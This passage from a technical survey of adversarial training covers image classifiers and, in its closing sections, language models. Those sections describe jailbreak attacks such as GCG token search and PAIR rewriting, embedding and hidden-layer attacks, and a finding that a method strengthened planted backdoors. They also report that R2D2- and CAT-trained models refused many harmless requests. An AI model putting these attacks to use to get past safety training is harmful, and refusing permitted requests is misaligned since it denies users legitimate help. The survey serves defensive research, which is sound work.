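A stored perturbation has to match the image's new crop and flip. When Zheng and colleagues reused perturbations without this adjustment, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. The choice of label to attack also affected accuracy. With the TRADES training loss, one-step ATTA reached 54.5% when the attack aimed away from the true label, but 52.1% when it aimed away from the network's prediction for the clean image, a prediction that changes with the weights.

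A simple bound shows why small delays do little harm. Suppose that δ is the worst perturbation at weights θ, and that training then moves the weights a distance d to θ′. Suppose also that, for every allowed input, the loss changes by at most c for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

φ(θ′) − L(θ′, x + δ, y) ≤ 2cd

The loss at δ can have fallen by at most cd, and the loss at any other perturbation can have risen by at most that much. After one update d is small, so the old perturbation is still nearly the worst, but after retraining to convergence d may be large and the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also explains the resets in ATTA, since weights change most at the start of training. In both free training and ATTA, the old perturbation is only a starting point for further gradient steps.

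*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar shortcut in a method for understanding a language model's weights. The method keeps one set of adversarial values throughout training and takes three steps to improve them on every batch. According to the paper, the model in training might trap these values at a poor local solution, making the adversarial loss useless, so the evaluation starts a new attack on every batch and runs it for more steps.

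### Which weights to attack when averaging

Combining several classifiers usually makes predictions more reliable, but then it is unclear which weights to attack during training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, call this the dilemma of decoupling. An attack on one classifier may be weak against the whole group, which is what people will eventually use, and the reverse is also true. Attacking the group also means training every member on the same examples, which makes the members more alike and removes much of the benefit of combining them.

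For example, averaging the scores of two linear classifiers with weights (1, −0.6) and (1, 0.4) gives a classifier with weights (1, −0.1). For an input labelled +1, the best attack on the average lowers the first feature by ε and raises the second by ε. This lowers the average score by 1.1ε but the second classifier's score by only 0.6ε, whereas the best attack on the second classifier alone lowers its score by 1.4ε. That attack lowers the average score by only 0.9ε.

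Hwang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by averaging successive weights of one network. They compute each attack from the current weights and update those same weights. At the end of every epoch, they replace the current weights with the running average, which Pan's method does only after a collapse. If the averaged weights are close together, the resulting network's output is nearly the same as the average of the predictions made with each set of weights.

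The attacks then exactly match the weights being updated and approximately match the average. Hwang and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training already has a small mismatch, because the final weights differ from all the earlier weights attacked during training. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which agrees with the gain from averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

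### Does answering the latest attack ever settle down?

Even an attack on the current weights can be out of date by the time the classifier has fully adapted to it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study an extreme version of adversarial training. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the latest weights, and the defender then finds the best possible weights for those perturbations. The classifier is linear, and the defender minimises

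the average of max(0, 1 − m) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where m is the margin, as in the logistic regression example, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

Suppose every input labelled +1 is (1, 0.1), every input labelled −1 is (−1, −0.1), λ is 1 and the budget is 0.3. As long as the margins stay below 1, the defender's best weights equal the perturbed input with label +1. If both weights are positive, the attack moves that input to (0.7, −0.2), so the second weight becomes negative. The next attack raises the second feature instead, giving (0.7, 0.4), so the second weight becomes positive again and the two rounds repeat forever.

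| Perturbed input | Best weights for it | Margin under the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.2) | 0.41 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.41 |
| (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.49 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The attacker cancels the second feature exactly, and the defender ignores it. Because the second weight is zero, all changes to that feature are equally harmful, so the attacker has no reason to switch. But a defender who always responds to the latest full-strength attack never reaches this equilibrium.

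Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the features are independent given the label, have opposite means for the two labels, and include some whose mean is smaller than the budget. The weight on such a feature cannot keep the same sign for two rounds in a row. This result alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they alternate in sign.

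Their proof that the weights never settle needs further conditions. One feature has the same sign as the label with probability p and the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features have positive means below half the budget and bounded variance. Write σ for the largest standard deviation among the weak features (at least 1 in the simplified statement) and ‖μ′‖ for the square root of the sum of their squared means. The condition is then

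p < 1 − ½ ( σ/‖μ′‖ + λ/(2‖μ′‖²) + σ√(2/λ) )

It holds when λ is large and there are enough weak features to make ‖μ′‖² much larger than λ. The weak features together are then so informative that the defender keeps relying on them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the example above has only one weak feature.

In the same linear game, an equilibrium always exists, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier, with zero weight on all weak features. More complex classifiers may have no such equilibrium, but *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that one exists under mild assumptions if both sides can choose at random. In the example, an attacker can make the second feature average zero by lowering it two times in three and raising it otherwise. The defender's best response is then to ignore that feature.

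Balcan and colleagues compared alternating play with directly minimising the worst-case loss, which has a formula for linear classifiers. On artificial data with about 2,000 weak features, alternating play reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a budget of 64 out of 255 and five weight updates per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating play and 80% with direct minimisation.

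With a single weight update per attack, the difference almost disappeared. Making two updates per attack instead lowered the robust accuracy of alternating play by 10 points, and making three lowered it by almost 20. The result with one update follows from the argument for treating the perturbation as fixed, because for a linear classifier a single update on a fresh attack is a step of direct minimisation. Balcan and colleagues nevertheless call this result surprising. In the two-feature example, single updates with a learning rate η below 1 eventually keep the second weight between −0.2η and 0.4η. The weight still changes sign, but a small enough learning rate keeps it arbitrarily close to zero.

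## How robust the trained image classifiers are, and what it costs

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust, but how much depends on the dataset, the network and the attack used for testing. In the first measurements, on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, adversarial training also cut its error on clean digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. The network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

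Mądry and colleagues used stronger attacks in both training and testing. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their PGD-trained networks at a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts, and 20 steps) | 89.3 | 45.8 |

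For comparison, the same MNIST design with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and they kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits well, but gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell and transfer attacks became less effective. The researchers explain this geometrically. A robust classifier has to put the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training image on the correct side of a boundary, rather than the image alone, and this can take a much more complicated boundary.

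### Testing with other attacks

Accuracy under the training attack is a poor measure of robustness because training can raise it by weakening the attack. Even a longer PGD attack may overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a one-step training method on CIFAR-10 reached 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 8.

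AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a ratio of differences between the network's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth is the gradient-free Square attack. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. They need no tuning for each network, so results from different papers are easier to compare. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

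RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It leaves out defences that use randomness or run an optimisation inside the classifier, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Its maintainers also welcome results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence. AutoAttack accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness, since a stronger attack may exist.

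A second strong test can make a robust accuracy figure more credible. Pan's one-step method scored 50.5% under AutoAttack and 50.4% under a separate suite called the constraint-relaxation attack. The other two attacks in AutoAttack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed.

### Current scores

Pan's score, from November 2026, is typical of the best small networks trained without extra data. Much higher scores come from larger networks and very large numbers of artificial training images.

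Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but they trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct images from generative models. Their network was a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width. They used ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

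Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the score to 75.3% without retraining. For each channel of signals inside a finished network, they compute the mean and standard deviation over the training set. They then replace every signal close to its channel's mean with the mean itself:

a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here a is the signal, μ the mean, σ the standard deviation, and α a constant chosen for the best robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

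This gain of 1.6 points needs more scrutiny than a gain from training would. The new function is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, and gradient attacks had overestimated the robustness of earlier MNIST networks with similar thresholds. AutoAttack only partly addresses this problem, by including Square, an attack that uses no gradients. An adaptive attack that replaces the flat part with a slope when computing gradients would be a more convincing test.

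On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4 out of 255. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and are based on a random sample of 1,000 images. The last row comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Network | Weights, in millions | Clean | AutoAttack |
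|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | about 1,000 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

Larger networks do better on both measures, but their training recipes also differ, so size may not explain all of the improvement. ViT-g/14 was trained on far more data than the others. Wang and colleagues used 5.12 billion samples at a resolution of only 84 pixels, then about 45 million at higher resolutions, with attacks of just two or three steps. Its 71.0% is well above the 62.1% that Amini and colleagues called a new ImageNet record.

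### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on artificial datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic artificial images, one formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the test loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is the loss that remains however large they become.

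With good artificial images, the formula implies that network size (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate. The previous CIFAR-10 record used too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network of 267 million.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.7% network, so the forecast is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes the same kind of network and training. Better methods could reduce the computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that such methods are needed.

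To see why accuracy might level off, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted well. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of the invalid images. Assuming the people would have correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

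The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but three researchers are a very small sample. The researchers also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%, which leaves a substantial gap even on images that people can still recognise. The invalid images show that copied labels can be wrong at the standard budget of 8, which many researchers treat as safe.

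### The cost of computing attacks

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update in ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is less than the 11 pairs of passes counted earlier, presumably because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. Measured times can still follow the count of passes closely. In Lin's thesis, training a 34-layer WideResNet took 98 seconds with a one-step attack, 147 with two steps and 536 with ten, almost exactly a ratio of 2 to 3 to 11.

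To save time, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of the images in each batch and train on the rest without perturbation. In one version, they favour images with a small margin (the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score). In another, they favour images whose weight gradients point in a similar direction to the batch average. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent.

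| Images attacked in training | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 11.6 |
| All | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| A random quarter | 71.3 | 30.2 |
| A quarter, chosen by margin | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| A quarter, chosen by gradient | 73.5 | 32.2 |

Using margin to choose which images to attack did better than attacking every image, but the comparison is weak because attacking every image gave only 38.0% accuracy. Other researchers have obtained 44% or more with 18-layer networks, even under stronger tests. The 11.6% accuracy of the network with no adversarial training is also odd, because PGD usually reduces the accuracy of such networks to zero.

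Training time fell from 256 minutes to 199, a 22% reduction, although Ye and colleagues call it nearly twofold. Attacking only a quarter of the images should have cut the time by more than half, judging by the number of passes through the network. Choosing the images and training on the clean batch evidently took up much of the time saved. Several of the one-step methods described earlier save far more time and have better test results.

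### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make a classifier less robust on new images. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training with multi-step attacks, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They found that this happens often. The decline is gradual and leaves much of the robustness in place, unlike the collapse that training with one-step attacks can cause. The PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues is an example of this gradual decline.

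The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping matched the gains of many newer training methods, and that no other single remedy they tried clearly improved on it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a version of it in 2014. They decided when to stop by their network's error on attacked held-out digits, because that error was still changing after the error on clean ones had almost leveled off.

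Averaging the weights over many updates also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark it raised scores even at the best checkpoints, so it did more than slow the decline. A third remedy is more data. To fit their formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on so many artificial images that they used most of them only once, which gave the classifiers little opportunity to memorise particular images. But their results suggest that low-quality artificial images make overfitting begin sooner.

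### Outside the training budget

A classifier may lose its robustness quickly once an attacker exceeds the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. It was at least as accurate against attacks with smaller budgets as at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. Tramèr and Boneh later found threshold filters in such a network, which probably explain the drop because they block changes to black pixels only up to the training budget.

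Robustness under a kind of limit not used in training is even less certain. Mądry and colleagues thought that their MNIST network also resisted perturbations limited by straight-line distance, but much of this apparent resistance was due to the masking described earlier. Some robustness does transfer between limits, and the network's design affects how much. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* replaced the single step that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness under the per-pixel limit used in training, and improved it more under two other kinds of limit.

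In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested much larger, visible changes. They laid semi-transparent geometric masks over half the images while fine-tuning an ImageNet network. The network became more robust to masks with other shapes but not to masks in new colours. The masks did not depend on the network's gradients, so this is closer to data augmentation than to training against current weights, but it still shows that training on particular changes can give only narrow protection.

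They also compared 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, under changes such as masks, corruptions and unusual artistic styles. The attacks' success rate fell by about 13 points with a tenfold increase in model size, and by about 3 points with a tenfold increase in data. Size therefore seems to help against visible changes as well, though these attacks did not search for the worst case.

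### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can reduce robustness even to the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier trained on few examples. Each input has one informative number, equal to r/2 for the label +1 and −r/2 for the label −1. The other numbers are random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change only the informative number, and by less than r/2, so its sign still gives the correct label.

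If there are more noise dimensions than training examples, a classifier can separate the examples by accidental patterns in the noise. Training chooses the classifier with the largest smallest margin, and it gives the informative number and the noise pattern weights in the ratio

(r/2 − ε) : γ

Here ε is the training budget and γ is the margin that the noise pattern alone can achieve on the training examples. A larger budget makes the informative number look less useful, so the classifier relies more on the noise, which is worthless for new inputs. Its error under an attack with test budget ε′ is

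Φ( −(r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε′) / (γσ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

When r = 12, σ = 1 and γ = 4.5, ordinary training gives an error of 0.4% under attack with a test budget of 4. This value of γ is about what 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions would give. Adversarial training with the same budget raises the error under attack to 19% and the error without an attack from practically zero to 0.4%. Larger training budgets always increase the error in this setting.

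Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on photographs of birds, where the attacker could change the lighting. With only 20 training images, adversarial training made the classifier slightly less sensitive to the attack but much less accurate on clean images, so its total error under attack rose. With enough images, adversarial training helped. The result applies to visible changes that remove information about the object, such as darkening, motion blur or covering part of it. It gives little reason to expect harm from the usual small pixel changes on a large dataset.

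### Must clean accuracy fall?

Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, review the main arguments. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-label problem in which no linear classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error. Nakkiran made this conflict more precise for linear classifiers on a particular problem:

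robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0

where γ is now just a positive exponent. If the clean error is close to zero, the robust error must be close to one. But Nakkiran drew a more hopeful conclusion, that the classifiers were too simple and a more flexible one might do well on both.

Morris and colleagues develop this second view for two labels, allowing the classifier to divide the inputs in any way. They compare the most robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, and prove that the two classifiers' decision regions stay close. The distance between the regions is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth, so the disagreement disappears as the budget ε shrinks to zero.

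The proof requires the probabilities of the two labels to cross cleanly at the boundary, and it bounds a distance rather than a number of errors. It therefore does not contradict the earlier example, in which the correct label alternates over intervals of length ε. In that example the budget is as wide as an interval, so moving the boundary by ε can reverse every label in the interval.

Their version for finite data has little practical use for images because it needs at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input values and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and a budget of ε = 8/255, even C = 1.5 requires a number of examples with more than 6,900 digits. A perfect classifier could avoid most of the loss, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone can train it from available data.

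The experiments partly fit Nakkiran's view. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier reached 93.7% clean accuracy, up from 87.3% in 2017, and was also far more robust. Larger ImageNet networks also improved on both measures. But ordinary training has improved too, and the best classifiers without adversarial training now score close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10, so the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed less than the robust networks' progress suggests. Network size and data clearly account for some of the lost clean accuracy, and the conflicting labels on invalid images may account for some of the rest.

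### What the networks have learned

Most of these perturbations hardly affect people, so one might expect a robust classifier to categorize images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the four ImageNet networks in the first rows of the table above. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the input of an image generator, so the results looked more natural than images made by changing pixels directly. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

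On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people predicted the same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two always disagreed and each person could side with only one. Individual networks could still have scored above or below that average, but none was consistently closer to people than the others.

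A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their classifications matched people's 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The networks' result is well above chance, so their categories partly match human ones, but clear differences remain.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the inputs that a network accepts as a given class. They started from random noise and changed it by gradient steps until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many independent directions the images varied in, using

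d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10.

For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a lower d, but even the most robust had a d far above that of real photographs. Only the few classes with the lowest d produced images that began to look like the class to a person.

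Salvatore and colleagues argue that a high dimension causes vulnerability, because a set that spreads in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, raising the dimension cuts the average squared distance from a random image to the set from about 500 to 50. The correlation between dimension and vulnerability across real networks is weaker evidence. Their search stops as soon as the network is confident, so if the network is easy to fool, the search ends on images that are still nearly all noise, which have a high dimension. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect vulnerability itself. Real photographs are also a narrow comparison, since a person would recognise a cat in many images that no camera would produce.

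Robust networks may resemble each other more than they resemble people. *Defense That Attacks* computed perturbations on small ImageNet networks and tried them on larger ones, using 2,000 images and a budget of 16. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean the perturbations transferred better.

| Source network | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
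|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Perturbations made using robust networks did more harm to both standard and robust networks, and harmed other robust networks most. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes different networks learn similar features, and it warns that publishing robust models could give attackers better tools. The perturbation limit was four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the figures overstate the danger at standard limits. Mądry and colleagues' transfer test on CIFAR-10 found an effect in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite for networks trained with a one-step attack, probably because of gradient masking.

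## Training text classifiers and language models against their own gradients

The attacks on images all depend on changing pixels slightly. Text can't be changed this way because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing between them. A network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and calculates with those. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along it almost always leads to a point that matches no token, so it doesn't produce a new sentence.

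Training can still use this gradient to perturb the embeddings, choose between real tokens, or perturb activations deeper in the network.

### Perturbing a text classifier's embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, concatenate a document's embeddings into a single input, s, and perturb that. At every training step, they use the current weights to compute the one-step perturbation δ under a limit on its L2 norm. The weight update then lowers the ordinary loss plus the loss on s + δ, with the document's label as the target. Computing δ takes one extra gradient per batch.

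The embeddings are also weights, so training can easily weaken the attack by making them so large that a change of length ε has almost no effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one across the vocabulary, counting common words more heavily. Image classifiers don't have this problem because training can't change the scale of the pixels.

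The method was meant to reduce ordinary errors, not to serve as a defence, since a real attacker can only submit words. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise in place of the attack gave 7.20%. Virtual adversarial training, which can also use unlabelled reviews, reached 5.91%. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. The researchers suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

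Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings, moving "bad" from third to 19th among the words nearest to "good". The two words presumably started out close because they fit into the same sentences. This change makes it harder for a small perturbation to reverse the meaning of a review.

### Robustness that comes from extreme confidence

Later researchers used embedding attacks to defend classifiers against real changes to text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, which cast doubt on DDi's results for text, explains how such defences can appear to work when they don't.

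A classifier divides its raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Changing the temperature changes the classifier's confidence but not which label it ranks first. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary Rotten Tomatoes classifier until its average confidence was 99.98% appeared to raise its accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, from 20.4% to 59.3%. None of this gain can be real, because the classifier still gives every text the same label as before. The attack tries edits and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label, so it has little to guide its search when that probability hardly changes.

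The illusion can also arise by accident. The researchers traced DDi's overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training, and adding that step to ordinary training was enough to produce the illusion. They exposed it with the test they had used on DDi, running each attack on a copy of the model with a calibrated temperature. The table gives accuracy in percent. DeepWordBug is an attack that changes characters.

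| Training | PWWS | PWWS, calibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4 | | 20.1 | |
| Ordinary, temperature then lowered | 59.3 | 20.5 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary with gradient normalisation | 53.0 | 21.4 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 26.7 | | 26.1 | |
| PGD on embeddings with gradient normalisation | 64.5 | 25.2 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

Extreme underconfidence also disrupts attacks, though less, and ordinary calibration failed to correct it. The researchers had to search for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy the most. Using that temperature reduced accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%.

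PGD on embeddings therefore gives about five or six points of real robustness to these two attacks, and at most two points against TextFooler, another attack that replaces words. Raising the training temperature to 200 worked better. At that temperature, the network must produce raw scores that are much further apart to fit the labels. Training this way without adversarial examples raised calibrated accuracy to 31.5% under PWWS and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Adding PGD gave 31.5% and 31.8%, so it provided no further benefit.

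### Embedding attacks on language models

A language model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, so the attack and the training need different targets. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use harmful requests x, each with a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always the same short refusal. At every training step, ten gradient steps on the current weights perturb the request's embeddings to make the harmful reply more likely. The weight update then lowers

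−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where x′ and y′ come from ordinary conversations. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third preserves the model's usefulness, because a model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. The training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The second term could fall without limit, so they almost switch it off below a threshold. They call the method CAT.

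The attack raises only the second term directly, so the attacker and the defender no longer share one loss, and Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply. The budget is also a weaker guide to robustness than it is for images. In the models with about 7 billion weights, each embedding could move by only 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length, which is normally much less than the distance between two tokens. Even a perfect defence within this budget wouldn't guarantee robustness to changed words, so any protection against attacks that use real text has to come from generalisation.

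Some of the robustness from CAT generalises to other attacks. On 40 harmful requests to Zephyr-7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens to add to the request, from 75% to 5%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral-7B, however, PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%. CAT also lowered Mistral's scores from 54.3% to 50.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

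Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because its loss compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model. On a small model called Gemma, CAPO reduced GCG's success rate by 52.5 points, while the same fine-tuning without attacks reduced it by only 2.5. Training with a one-step attack reduced it by 62.5 points but lowered benchmark scores slightly more. It showed no sign of the collapse seen in image classifiers, but this was a single preliminary experiment with one test attack.

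To check for gradient masking, they removed the limit on the embedding attack, which then broke every model, as it should. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so this is thin evidence that one loss can stand in for the other.

### Searching for real tokens

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, introduced R2D2, a training method that uses GCG to generate attacks made of real tokens. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make the harmful reply more likely. Like FGSM, it relies on a straight-line approximation. This is inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a whole token, so GCG then runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best.

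Attacking one request from scratch takes about 20 minutes on a high-end processor. R2D2 therefore reuses old perturbations, as free training does. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps on the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, with ordinary conversations in the loss as well.
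4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool.

Each request comes up about once every 22 updates, so its attack starts out optimized against older weights, but it always gets some steps against the current weights before the model trains on it.

In HarmBench's tests, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model known for refusing harmful requests. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, which suggested that it was only slightly less useful.

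That conclusion was too generous, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the same commanding style as the harmful ones. It refused to tell a story when told to, but agreed when asked politely. Apparently it had learned to recognise the style of its training requests as well as their content. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal this, partly because they often leave out the chat format used for users' messages. With that format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. The CAT-trained Zephyr also had this problem, refusing 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

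Training R2D2 took 16 hours on eight processors. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes for it, compared with 234,000 for CAT. They assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, while HarmBench reports 500 updates with eight requests each, which would come to about 10 million passes. CAT needs far less computation by either estimate.

### Perturbing hidden layers

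Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at one or more hidden layers. Researchers hope that these layers represent meaning more directly than the input text does, so that an attack there can trigger a bad behaviour even when nobody knows which words would.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tested this on a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. The researchers used PGD to perturb the third of its 24 layers in ways that raised its loss, and trained it to give the correct label anyway. On adversarial texts written by people, this improved a combined measure of clean and robust performance by about 1% over training against embedding attacks. In experiments with a language model, every method they tried, including random noise, strengthened planted backdoors under some settings. They also found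 that the method was sensitive to the choice of layer and that the size of the perturbation was hard to interpret.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack, in which PGD perturbs four layers at once, each with its own budget, to make a harmful reply more likely. The attack changes only the activations at the request's token positions, and the model is then trained to favour a refusal over the harmful reply. On Llama 3 8B, adding both embedding and hidden-layer attacks to ordinary refusal training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

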